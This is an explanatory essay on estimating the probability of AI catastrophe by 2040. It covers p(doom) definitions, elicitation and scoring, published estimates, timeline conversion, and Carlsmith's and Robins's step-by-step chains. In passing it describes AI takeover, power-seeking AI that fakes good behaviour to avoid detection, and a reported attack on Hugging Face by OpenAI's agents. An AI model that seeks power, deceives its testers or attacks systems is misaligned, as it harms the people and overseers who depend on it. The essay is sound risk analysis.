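# Estimating the probability of AI doom by 2040, and whether a range of 10 to 90 percent can become one number

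## What a p(doom) figure is

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. People who work on AI have traded such figures among themselves for years, and one made headlines in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints his posts, including the claim that those who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), replied that Coxon was right. CBS News'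 *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the estimate in his reply: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Hubinger then narrowed the claim. He thinks the risk from present models is low, and he worries about a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems start to build their own successors. The first post drew more than 10 million views, according to a BBC count cited in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior Anthropic employees tend to be more worried. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said she was shocked and wondered whether some of this was publicity ahead of the two companies' stock market listings.

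Press coverage introduced small errors into Hubinger's figure. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the timeframe for AI wiping out humanity as "this decade", which apparently combines Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's percentage and shortens ten years to about four. The body of the article gives the correct timeframe. The French-language L'Express credited the figure to Coxon and rounded "more than 10%" to 10%. Hubinger gave a lower bound on the probability of extinction specifically, by about September 2036, and set no upper bound. His figure for 2040 must be at least as high, because four extra years cannot make extinction less likely to have happened.

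### A degree of belief

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability. It can't be an observed frequency, like the share of drivers who make an insurance claim each year, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built superhuman AI. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to watching a match and thinking that one team has a 20% chance of winning. You can think that, and bet accordingly, even if the two teams have never met before. Unlike an observed frequency, a person's figure may also shift with whatever they happen to be thinking about, without any new information, as the explainer concedes.

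A standard way to find out someone's credence in an event is to offer them a prize and let them choose between winning it if the event happens and winning it if a ten-sided die shows 1. Their credence is above 10% if they prefer to rely on the event and below 10% if they prefer the die. The tester then changes the die, by letting it win on 1 or 2 or by giving it a hundred sides, until the person has no preference. The die's chance of winning is then equal to their credence. The test doesn't require a theory of where the belief came from, so it also works on people who insist that they have no number.

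Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction after the event, so the usual solution is to pay the person predicting doom up front. In the podcast episode *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Liron Shapira gives a 50% chance that civilisation ends by 2040. Ignoring interest, he should think it fair to take $100 today and promise to repay $200 in 2040 if there is still anyone to pay, because he sees a 50% chance that he never has to. For someone at 10%, the fair repayment is about $111. People's actual behaviour is a less precise guide to their probabilities. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the chance that humanity doesn't have another decade at more than 50%, and he says in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’* that he does not save for retirement. That is consistent with his figure, but someone at 30% might also not save, as might someone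 with a modest salary.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, gave a figure of 10 to 20% in August 2026. It reports that he also said anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess, and "They're just giving you their gut feeling." Most p(doom) figures probably are gut feelings, but they can still be called credences, because a gut feeling passes the die test. Whether anyone else should give them any weight is a separate and harder question.

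### The arithmetic that comes with it

Credences follow the ordinary rules of probability, so they can also be expressed as odds, which come up often in arguments about doom. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so 20% is odds of 1:4 and 10% is odds of 1:9. They are useful because they show differences near 0% and 100% that percentages obscure. Going from 50% to 59% raises the odds from 1:1 to about 1.4:1, while going from 90% to 99%, also nine points, raises them from 9:1 to 99:1.

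A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true. Suppose someone gives 60% to superintelligence arriving by 2040, and 50% to doom by 2040 if it does arrive. Their unconditional probability of doom by 2040 is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, plus whatever they allow for doom from less capable systems. Two people who give figures of 50% and 30% may therefore hold the same view, if the first is giving the conditional probability and the second the unconditional one.

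An expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses it to explain why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. If mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is 0.001 times a world population of a little over eight billion, so his 0.1% must mean a tenth of a percentage point. If it meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer would be ten times smaller. People often confuse these two readings.

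The remaining two terms are about marking forecasts. A forecaster has good calibration if stated probabilities match how often things happen: of a hundred events that she calls 20% likely, about twenty should occur. The Brier score grades forecasts one at a time. Take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if the event occurs. What makes the score attractive is that it punishes bluffing. For someone whose real credence is $p$ but who reports $q$, the expected score is

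$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

and its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, so the best available report is $q = p$, the truth. A person who believes 10% and says 10% expects a score of 0.09. If she says 30% to get attention, she expects 0.13.

All of this works nicely for elections and badly for extinction. If people are still here in 2041, anybody who said 0.01% for 2040 will have a nearly perfect score, Shapira will have 0.25, and someone who said 95% will have 0.90. If people aren't here, nobody does the sums. The low numbers win in every world that contains a scorekeeper, whether or not they were reasonable. Nor would survival refute Shapira by much, since it is only twice as likely if the true risk was nil as it is if the true risk was 50%. (Catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a permanent loss of human control, are less hopeless in this respect, though it is not clear that anyone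 would be in the mood.)

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, argued that a prediction needs an objective measure of what counts and a deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is everyone's death. Tetlock is now part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters happen often enough to check the forecasts, and the forecasters' record on them might help us judge their forecasts of the larger ones. They put the chance of the largest at under 5% by 2050. Nobody knows how far skill at predicting smaller disasters carries over to predicting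 human extinction.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is by a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well and, increasingly, the dangers of AI. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suggested that doom sells, and that people who predict the end of the world often have plans to save it. Wendy Hall suspected much the same seventeen years later.

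AI safety researchers were using the term "p(doom)" in published discussions by late 2021. It spread much more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton left Google and began to warn about the technology. Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in a column first published in the Financial Times on 23 September 2026. He was unhappy about this, and wondered whether the ritual exchange of estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

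Some people inside the field also want to drop the term. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that it may refer to the probability that AI kills everyone within ten years, that it does so within two centuries, or that everyone dies shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it ever does. The case for keeping numbers is that words are worse. *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean below 1% to one speaker and below 20% to another, so they can seem to agree without noticing the difference. King's complaint seems to me a reason to state the event, time frame and any conditions along with the number, not to drop the number.

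### Who says what

The figures below are people's own statements, with whatever outcome and conditions they attached. Scribner reports the figures from Hinton and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Business Today reports the one from Soares.

| Person | Figure | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity, no deadline | April 2024 |
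| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "doom", no deadline | August 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome, no deadline | September 2025 |
| Liron Shapira | 50% | civilisation ends by 2040 | undated, 2025 or later |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute | 50% | doom if someone creates superintelligence | October 2026 |
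| Nate Soares | over 50% | humanity gone within ten years | October 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author | over 95% | "doom", no deadline | undated |

The highest and lowest figures in the table are the least reliable guides to what anyone thinks now. LeCun's is two and a half years old, and Yudkowsky's circulates without a date. LeCun originally said that AI was less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. In the more recent remark that Scribner quotes, he calls any figure a wild guess and says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a weaker claim, because a nuclear war is a good deal likelier than a giant asteroid strike, and it would be compatible with a number well above 0.01%. Amodei's range is a year old. Hinton had already given the same 10 to 20% in June 2024, but he explained then that his own reasoning put the figure above 50% before he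 took account of people who disagree with him, so one person can evidently hold two p(doom)s sincerely at the same time.

Averaging this column would be a mistake because the rows describe different events, and people mostly get onto such lists by saying something quotable, whereas AI researchers in surveys typically give figures far below Yudkowsky's. Only Shapira's figure is explicitly for 2040. Hubinger's and Soares's figures imply a minimum for each of them for that year, and the others don't imply anything definite about it.

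Even so, the rows differ too much for wording to explain the whole gap. In odds, LeCun's figure is about 1 to 10,000 and Yudkowsky's is 19 to 1, a ratio of nearly 200,000, though both have spent decades thinking about artificial intelligence. A reader who wants a figure for 2040 therefore has to ask how people produce these numbers and whether some methods are better than others. Some people decline to give a single number. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, answered "10 to 90 percent" in July 2023. The reader also has to ask what such a range tells us.

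## Fixing the outcome, the date and the conditions

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, published his probabilities for several really bad outcomes from AI. He did so largely because some people had misinterpreted figures he gave on a podcast. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI (AI good enough to make human labour obsolete), and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those same ten years. Any of the three could be called his p(doom), and lists of famous people's estimates usually give his as 50%, apparently by rounding up the 46%.

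Anyone comparing two estimates has to know which catastrophe each one covers, what may cause it, and by when. They also have to know what each estimate assumes and whether it allows for the precautions people are likely to take.

### The outcome and its cause

Christiano's figures overlap, and he shows how they fit together.

| Outcome | Probability | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build, 7% from smarter AI that those systems build later |
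| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

Takeover here means that AI systems that don't share our values govern the world. Most people survive in roughly half of Christiano's takeover scenarios, because he thinks an AI that cared even slightly about humans might let them live. Humanity is still disempowered in those scenarios, meaning it permanently and severely loses control over its future, which can happen with or without deaths. None of his rows strictly describes extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half.

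A comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines a conversation between two people who define doom differently. Alice means disempowerment and says her p(doom) is 90%. Bob takes doom to mean AIs killing everyone, asks why they would, and says 5%. Bob also thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, but he finds it acceptable in exchange for the technology and doesn't call it doom. Their estimates of disempowerment are only 5 percentage points apart, but they leave believing they disagree by 85. Similarly, someone who expects AI to kill 99.999% of people and keep a few thousand for study can honestly report a p(doom) near zero if doom means extinction.

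Extinction is the easiest outcome to define and assign a date to. Disempowerment covers more of what worries people, but it is harder to define and confirm, because someone has to decide how much control humanity must lose, and nobody in 2040 could know that the loss was permanent.

Which causes you count matters about as much. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, and the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at perhaps 8%. Its author looks like a sceptic if you count only misaligned AI, but if the two risks don't overlap, they total over 10%, which is near Hubinger's lower bound.

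The blogger Scott Alexander's figures have a similar split. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will want to, and calls this his p(doom). If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential is permanently curtailed some other way, for instance by a regime with abhorrent values or a nuclear war during the development of superintelligence. The combined probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%.

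King notes that many people also use the term for catastrophes unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war and climate change. Even if only AI catastrophes count, some cases are borderline. Christiano would not describe a war that follows a burst of AI-driven technological change as death "from AI", although he doubts that the distinction would comfort anyone. A workable rule is to count any catastrophe that would not have happened without advanced AI. This includes misuse and most of Christiano's 9%, but excludes a nuclear war unrelated to AI.

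### The date, the condition and the precautions

Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's much-cited estimate goes to 2070, and according to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. The same person can hold very different numbers for different dates. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that today's language models won't lead to human-level AI, but that human-level AI will be hard to align when it arrives. They would give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030.

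Stating two figures can expose a disagreement that one figure conceals. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Shapira's podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9%. Extinction by 2050 therefore accounts for at least three quarters of his p(doom). A LessWrong commenter who objected to this has a p(doom) of 60% but puts the probability of extinction by 2050 at only 10%, close to Buterin's figure.

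Conditions are harder to fix than dates because people often leave them unstated. The most common condition is that somebody builds superintelligence. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post that reprints Yudkowsky's complaints about the term, recommends at least separating the probability of doom if we build superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the probability all things considered. One reply objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because techniques will have changed by then. The first probability may therefore be much higher than the actual risk, and people will quote it as a forecast anyway.

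The remaining choice is whether to count the precautions that people are likely to take. Christiano counted them when he guessed that the chance of takeover was 22% with realistic policy efforts to avoid it. He guessed 50% with no such effort, though he admitted that it isn't clear what "no effort" would mean. Alexander puts the chance of hostile AI at 50% if companies pursue safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives push them, and at 20% given what they do now. Another participant in these debates put the chance of anyone being alive in a hundred years at 7%, or 98% if all AI research stopped. Two people with the same view of the technology can give very different estimates because one of them trusts governments to step in. Someone can even have a low p(doom) *because* they think AI is extremely dangerous, if they expect everyone to notice and slow down.

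A question that fixes the outcome, date and conditions could be "What is the probability that, by 31 December 2040, AI has caused human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, counting misuse as well as misaligned AI, and given the precautions you expect people to take?" It helps to ask also for the chance that AI capable of this arrives by then, and the chance of doom if it does. Otherwise someone who thinks such AI would be safe may give the same answer as someone who thinks it is unlikely to arrive by then.

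### Whether a better question is enough

King's complaint about ambiguity mostly disappears once the question is written out, which he recommends doing with people who understand probability. The participant with the 7% figure asked a critic of the term whether his statement was also badly misleading. The critic said it was not at all misleading, because the participant had given a time frame and said what would change the figure.

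King has other objections that careful wording doesn't answer. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, and that they will reject an unfamiliar claim along with the probability attached to it. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change without first teaching people to think in Bayesian probabilities, and a long, precisely worded question won't win over the general public. King also thinks that people worried about AI now use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the group, which makes the reported figures less trustworthy. These are reasons to be careful about where one uses a number, but they don't show that the number is useless to someone trying to make up their own mind.

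Yudkowsky's objections are harder to answer in full. He wants estimates of doom to be conditional on particular actions, which a better question can specify. He notes that people with the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen, and the extra numbers help somewhat with this. He also thinks that forcing vague intuitions into numbers may distort a person's thinking, that most people lack the calibration training to produce a meaningful figure, and that the number's real social role is as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Rewording the question does little to answer these last three objections, and whether the people answering are good at estimating such probabilities is an empirical question.

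He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter on the post asked whether the policy was supposed to come from a regulator, a treaty or the private resolve of twenty people at the top AI companies. Another couldn't tell whether "prevent" meant reducing the probability of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. That seems a serious problem for a question meant to replace p(doom), because answering it requires estimating the probability of extinction under each policy, which means several p(doom)s instead of one.

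Another commenter thought it perfectly reasonable to ask for the probability of AI takeover, and crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving a bottom line. *In partial defence of p(doom)* proposes a more modest use for the figure, which is deciding what to talk about. If an employee of an AI company says less than 1%, its author explains the basic arguments; if the employee says 80%, the two of them can go straight to what someone in that job should do. Shapira makes a similar case for asking all his podcast guests, though he allows that the answer may carry only about one bit of information. Even this use can fail when nobody has defined the outcome. Someone who expects AI to take over but leave people alive might answer below 1%, and would then hear the basic arguments for a danger they already believe in.

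### From other dates to 2040

Most published figures don't stop at 2040, so a reader has to convert them. The quick way is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that the risk is the same in every year in which doom hasn't yet happened. If someone gives probability $p$ over $D$ years, the probability over $T$ years is then

$$1-(1-p)^{T/D}$$

Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a decade from September 2026. If the yearly risk is constant, extending that period to the end of 2040, about 14.3 years, raises the figure to more than about 14% (1 − 0.9^1.43). In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer was 14.4% over a hundred years. Seventeen of those years fall before the end of 2040, and on the same assumption the risk for that period is 2.6%.

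The method works for earthquakes but fits AI poorly, because it spreads the survey's 14.4% evenly over a century, as though 2024 were as dangerous as the year after someone builds a superintelligence. Suppose a respondent was sure that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 and that any disaster would follow within ten years. Then all of the 14.4% risk comes by 2040. If the respondent expected superintelligence in 2060, almost none of it does. The constant-hazard answer of 2.6% fits neither belief. Converting Hubinger's estimate this way has the same flaw, since the danger he has in mind begins only once AI starts to build its successors. If he expects that soon, most of the danger may have passed by 2036, and his 2040 figure would be barely above his ten-year one. If he expects it around 2035, the following four years could be the most dangerous, and the converted figure of 14% would be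 too low.

A better method starts from when the AI arrives. Divide the years to 2040 into periods, and for each one multiply the chance $a_i$ that dangerously capable AI arrives then, the chance $r_i$ of doom given that arrival, and the share $s_i$ of that doom that falls before the end of 2040. Then add up the results:

$$P(\text{doom by end of 2040})=\sum_i a_i\,r_i\,s_i$$

Suppose the chance of arrival is 30% by the end of 2030, 20% in 2031–35 and 15% in 2036–40, and the risk given arrival is 30% in each period. Earlier arrival leaves more time for doom to occur by 2040, so suppose the shares of that risk that fall by then are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of doom by 2040 is then 0.3 × (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3) = 0.3 × 0.455, or about 13.7%. Someone with these beliefs who also thinks that such AI is bound to arrive eventually has an undated p(doom) of 30%, more than twice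 the 2040 figure.

The risk can differ between periods. If early arrival is more dangerous because safety researchers have had less time, and the risks are 40%, 30% and 20%, the answer rises to 15.9%.

### What the timeline forecasts do to the number

The arrival chances in that example were invented, but people do forecast them, mostly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. An early 2025 copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a median of April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038. By late October 2025, about eight months later, the median had moved back three years to June 2033, and the later quartile had moved to June 2045. The median has since moved slightly earlier, to September 2032 in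 a copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 and October 2032 on Metaculus in late July.

Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The experts on LEAP, a panel described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), expect AGI much later. Their median probability of AGI before 2100 is 80%. If it arrives by then, they give it a 25% chance of coming by 2039 and 50% by 2050. (Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, have a median of 2047.) Multiplying the experts' 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

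The table shows the formula's results for these forecasts, with the same 30% risk and the same shares, and with AGI treated as the dangerous arrival. The forecasters published only a few points each, so the figures in between come from straight lines drawn between those points, and the figure for the last period of the early 2025 forecast is extrapolated.

| Forecast | AGI by end of 2030 | 2031–35 | 2036–40 | Doom by end of 2040 |
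|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 30% | 20% | 15% | 13.7% |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | 52% | 16% | 10% | about 18% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 37% | 18% | 10% | about 15% |
| Alexander, *My AI Opinions* | 36% | 17% | 11% | about 14% |
| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 6% | 8% | 8% | about 4% |

So timelines alone can move the answer from 4% to 18%, even if everyone agrees on how dangerous the AI is. The LEAP row is the least certain, because the experts' published quartiles don't show how they spread their probability over the years before 2039. The result could range from 2% to nearly 6%, depending on how early or late that probability falls.

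Some of the gap between LEAP and the others comes from how LEAP defines AGI. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and the forecast date is when most panellists agree that it exists. An AI that cost more than that could presumably still take over the world. The experts' near-term forecasts also look slow. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. One benchmark is weak evidence about 2040, but it gives anyone who accepts the 30% a reason to treat 4% as on the low side.

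AGI may also be the wrong event to date, because doom depends on when AI could take over. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, doubts that anyone can define that point clearly enough to prevent years of argument about whether we've passed it. Alexander tries to define it as a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI whose goal was to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that it comes within three years of AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

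Those gaps make a large difference. Combining them with his AGI dates gives about a 28% chance that AI passes the point of no return by the end of 2040. This again uses straight lines between his figures, and it assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Multiplying the 28% by his 20% gives 5.5%. Using 44% instead, which includes the dictatorships and other failures, gives about 12%. Both results date doom from when it becomes unavoidable, and the deaths, if any, might come later.

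His timelines also assume no international pause on AI research, although he gives a 40% chance to a well-designed one between the United States and China before the point of no return. He considered lowering his p(doom) to 12% to account for this but decided against it, partly because a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". Delay does lower the probability of doom by a fixed date, however, and he thinks a good pause could delay the danger by twenty to fifty years, which would move most of it past 2040. If every such pause moved the danger past 2040, his 5.5% would fall to 3.3%. That is probably too big a cut, because he expects pauses mainly in worlds where AI arrives late, and those worlds contributed little to the 2040 risk. The same views that give him a 20% p(doom) therefore give somewhere between 3.3% and 5.5% for 2040.

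## Building the number from a chain of steps

The table of 2040 figures above rests on an invented number, a 30% chance of doom once dangerously capable AI arrives. People who want something better often split the path to doom into steps, estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For steps $A_1$ to $A_n$,

$$P(A_1\cap\dots\cap A_n)=P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

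where the vertical bar means "given". This is a theorem of probability, so nobody can object to the multiplication itself. The arguments are about the numbers people put into it and the routes to doom that a chain leaves out. The attraction is that somebody with no idea how likely doom is may still have a view on whether companies will want to build AI agents, and two people whose totals differ can look for the step where they disagree.

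### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) built the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict how power over people would affect those plans.

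| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
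| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, drastically reducing the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a short reason for each number. His 20% doubt about incentives is that collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work instead. On alignment, he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, and he wasn't sure how common it would be for an AI to fake good behaviour without anyone noticing. The 40% for disempowerment reflects the distance between a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, and losing control of the world. (Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion, on an estimate he cites, and left humans in charge.)

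The 5% covers only AI that seeks power against its makers' intentions, so it leaves out AI that empowers the wrong people. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if somebody builds the systems out of scientific curiosity.

These figures are out of date. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't revise the individual premises. Even certainty about the first two would only bring the product to 9.9%, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about a later step, or about the routes outside the chain. The 20% chance that nobody has much reason to build AI agents is also hard to defend today, since companies now compete to sell them.

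Carlsmith's chain estimates risk by 2070, so it has to be converted to give a figure for 2040. Its last five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is his estimate of the risk if APS systems become feasible by 2070. If we replace the invented 30% with 7.9%, and use the October 2025 Metaculus dates for AGI in place of dates for APS systems, the 2040 figure is about 3.9%. That is probably too low even as an estimate based on his 2021 views, because part of his optimism about alignment came from having fifty years to work on it.

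### How far small changes move the total

Lowering every premise by ten percentage points reduces the product to 1.6%. Raising each by ten, with the last capped at 100%, increases it to 12.7%, nearly eight times as much. Few people can tell whether they believe something at 40% or at 50%, but raising one premise from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25. Raising the last premise from 95% to 100% multiplies it by about 1.05, so effort is best spent on the premises with low probabilities.

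Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, a range that narrowed a little when he sampled from distributions instead. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. A total of 40% doesn't require extreme inputs, since raising each of six premises from 61% to 86% raises the product from his original 5% to about 40%. The product of six guesses is therefore too imprecise to report to a decimal place.

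### Robins and the eleven claims

In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Liam Robins, then a mathematics student in Washington, gives his estimate to two decimal places and shows all his working. He started from a list of eleven claims that Liron Shapira calls the Doom Train. Anyone who doesn't expect doom supposedly has to accept at least one of them. Robins gave a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040, 30% that intelligence brings moral goodness, 20% that people will catch and stop a misaligned AGI, 50% that AI won't try to conquer the universe, and 20% that researchers will find a way to align superintelligence.

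The claims describe more than one path to doom. Robins gave 80% to peace *if* researchers solve alignment, so the remaining 20% is a second path rather than another step in the first. If you treat every claim he scored as a step in a single chain and multiply, you get 3.7%. He used a flowchart instead and got 30.63%.

He then multiplied that by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters see little danger, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments didn't seem alarmed. The result was a 2.76% probability of doom by 2040. His later estimates differed mainly because he changed these three multipliers.

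| When | From the claims | After discounts | What he changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.63% | 2.76% | |
| 23 June 2025 | 37.5% | 3.38% | Cut the chance that AI is aligned by default from 40% to 15%, after reading Anthropic's research on misaligned agents |
| Debate with Shapira | about 38% | 8% | Weakened the discounts |
| 2026 | 42.22% | 17.42% | Dropped two discounts and gave the superforecasters a 60% weight |

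The 8% came on air in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, when Shapira challenged the discounts one by one. A year later, however, Robins started his revision from 3.38%. He raised his probability that people would stop a rogue AI from 20% to 30%, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed companies and officials without being catastrophic. Changes to other claims increased his estimate of doom, which was now 42.22% before discounts. The old discounts would have reduced that to 3.8%, so nearly all of the rise to his new final figure of 17.42% came from changing the discounts. Dropping the ones for AI insiders and failed prophecies takes the figure to 8.4%. The rest of the rise came from trusting the superforecasters less. Instead of multiplying by 0.2, he averaged his 42.22% with their median of 0.88% (for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050),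 giving theirs a 60% weight that he calls largely arbitrary.

Robins also made a mistake in the original discounts. He called them Bayes factors, which measure how much likelier some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A Bayes factor should multiply the odds, but Robins multiplied the probability. Applying the discounts to the odds turns 30.63% into about 3.8% and 37.5% into about 5.1%. There is probably some double counting too, because superforecasters presumably know that earlier prophets of doom were wrong.

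### When one step is evidence about the next

Double counting is one form of the more general problem of treating related things as separate. Shapira himself warned Robins that the stops on the Doom Train aren't independent events whose probabilities anyone can rigorously multiply. He suspected a proper model would have 11,000 stops.

Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of being hard and a 50% chance of being easy. Doom requires three failures, each 90% likely if alignment is hard and 10% likely if it is easy. The probability of doom is then the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Each failure on its own has a 50% chance, but multiplying 50% three times gives only 12.5%, because it ignores that the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard. The chain rule gives the correct 36.5% if the estimates rise to reflect that evidence, from 50% for the first failure to 82% for the second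 given the first and 89% for the third given both.

Splitting a prediction into more stages can make almost any conclusion look improbable, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. People are reluctant to call any stage very likely, they raise their estimates too little on the assumption that earlier stages were passed, and they forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. The usual example is Nate Silver's breakdown of Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages at which he might fail. Trump passed them all, and a candidate who has survived the first three is evidently stronger than he looked at the start.

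Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, worries that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from this fallacy. He argues that a person trying to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, regardless of the subject. Soares's own probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 69%.

Carlsmith replied that some stories do need many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you *should* multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in splitting an argument at its natural divisions and making any hidden common cause a separate premise. In Trump's case, that premise would have been that he was an unusually good campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggested very rapid progress or general human incompetence. He also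 conceded that he had been thinking of revising the 40% for disempowerment, because a world that lets AI do a trillion dollars of damage may well be one that loses control altogether.

The fallacy affects a long chain only if its conditional estimates are too cautious. It is harder to tell whether Carlsmith's were. His appendix has a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If the number of steps were keeping his answer low, halving it should have raised the total considerably. But he deliberately tried to keep the versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence that it wasn't. The shorter version should come out slightly higher, since it also counts catastrophes in which nobody had strong incentives to build the systems.

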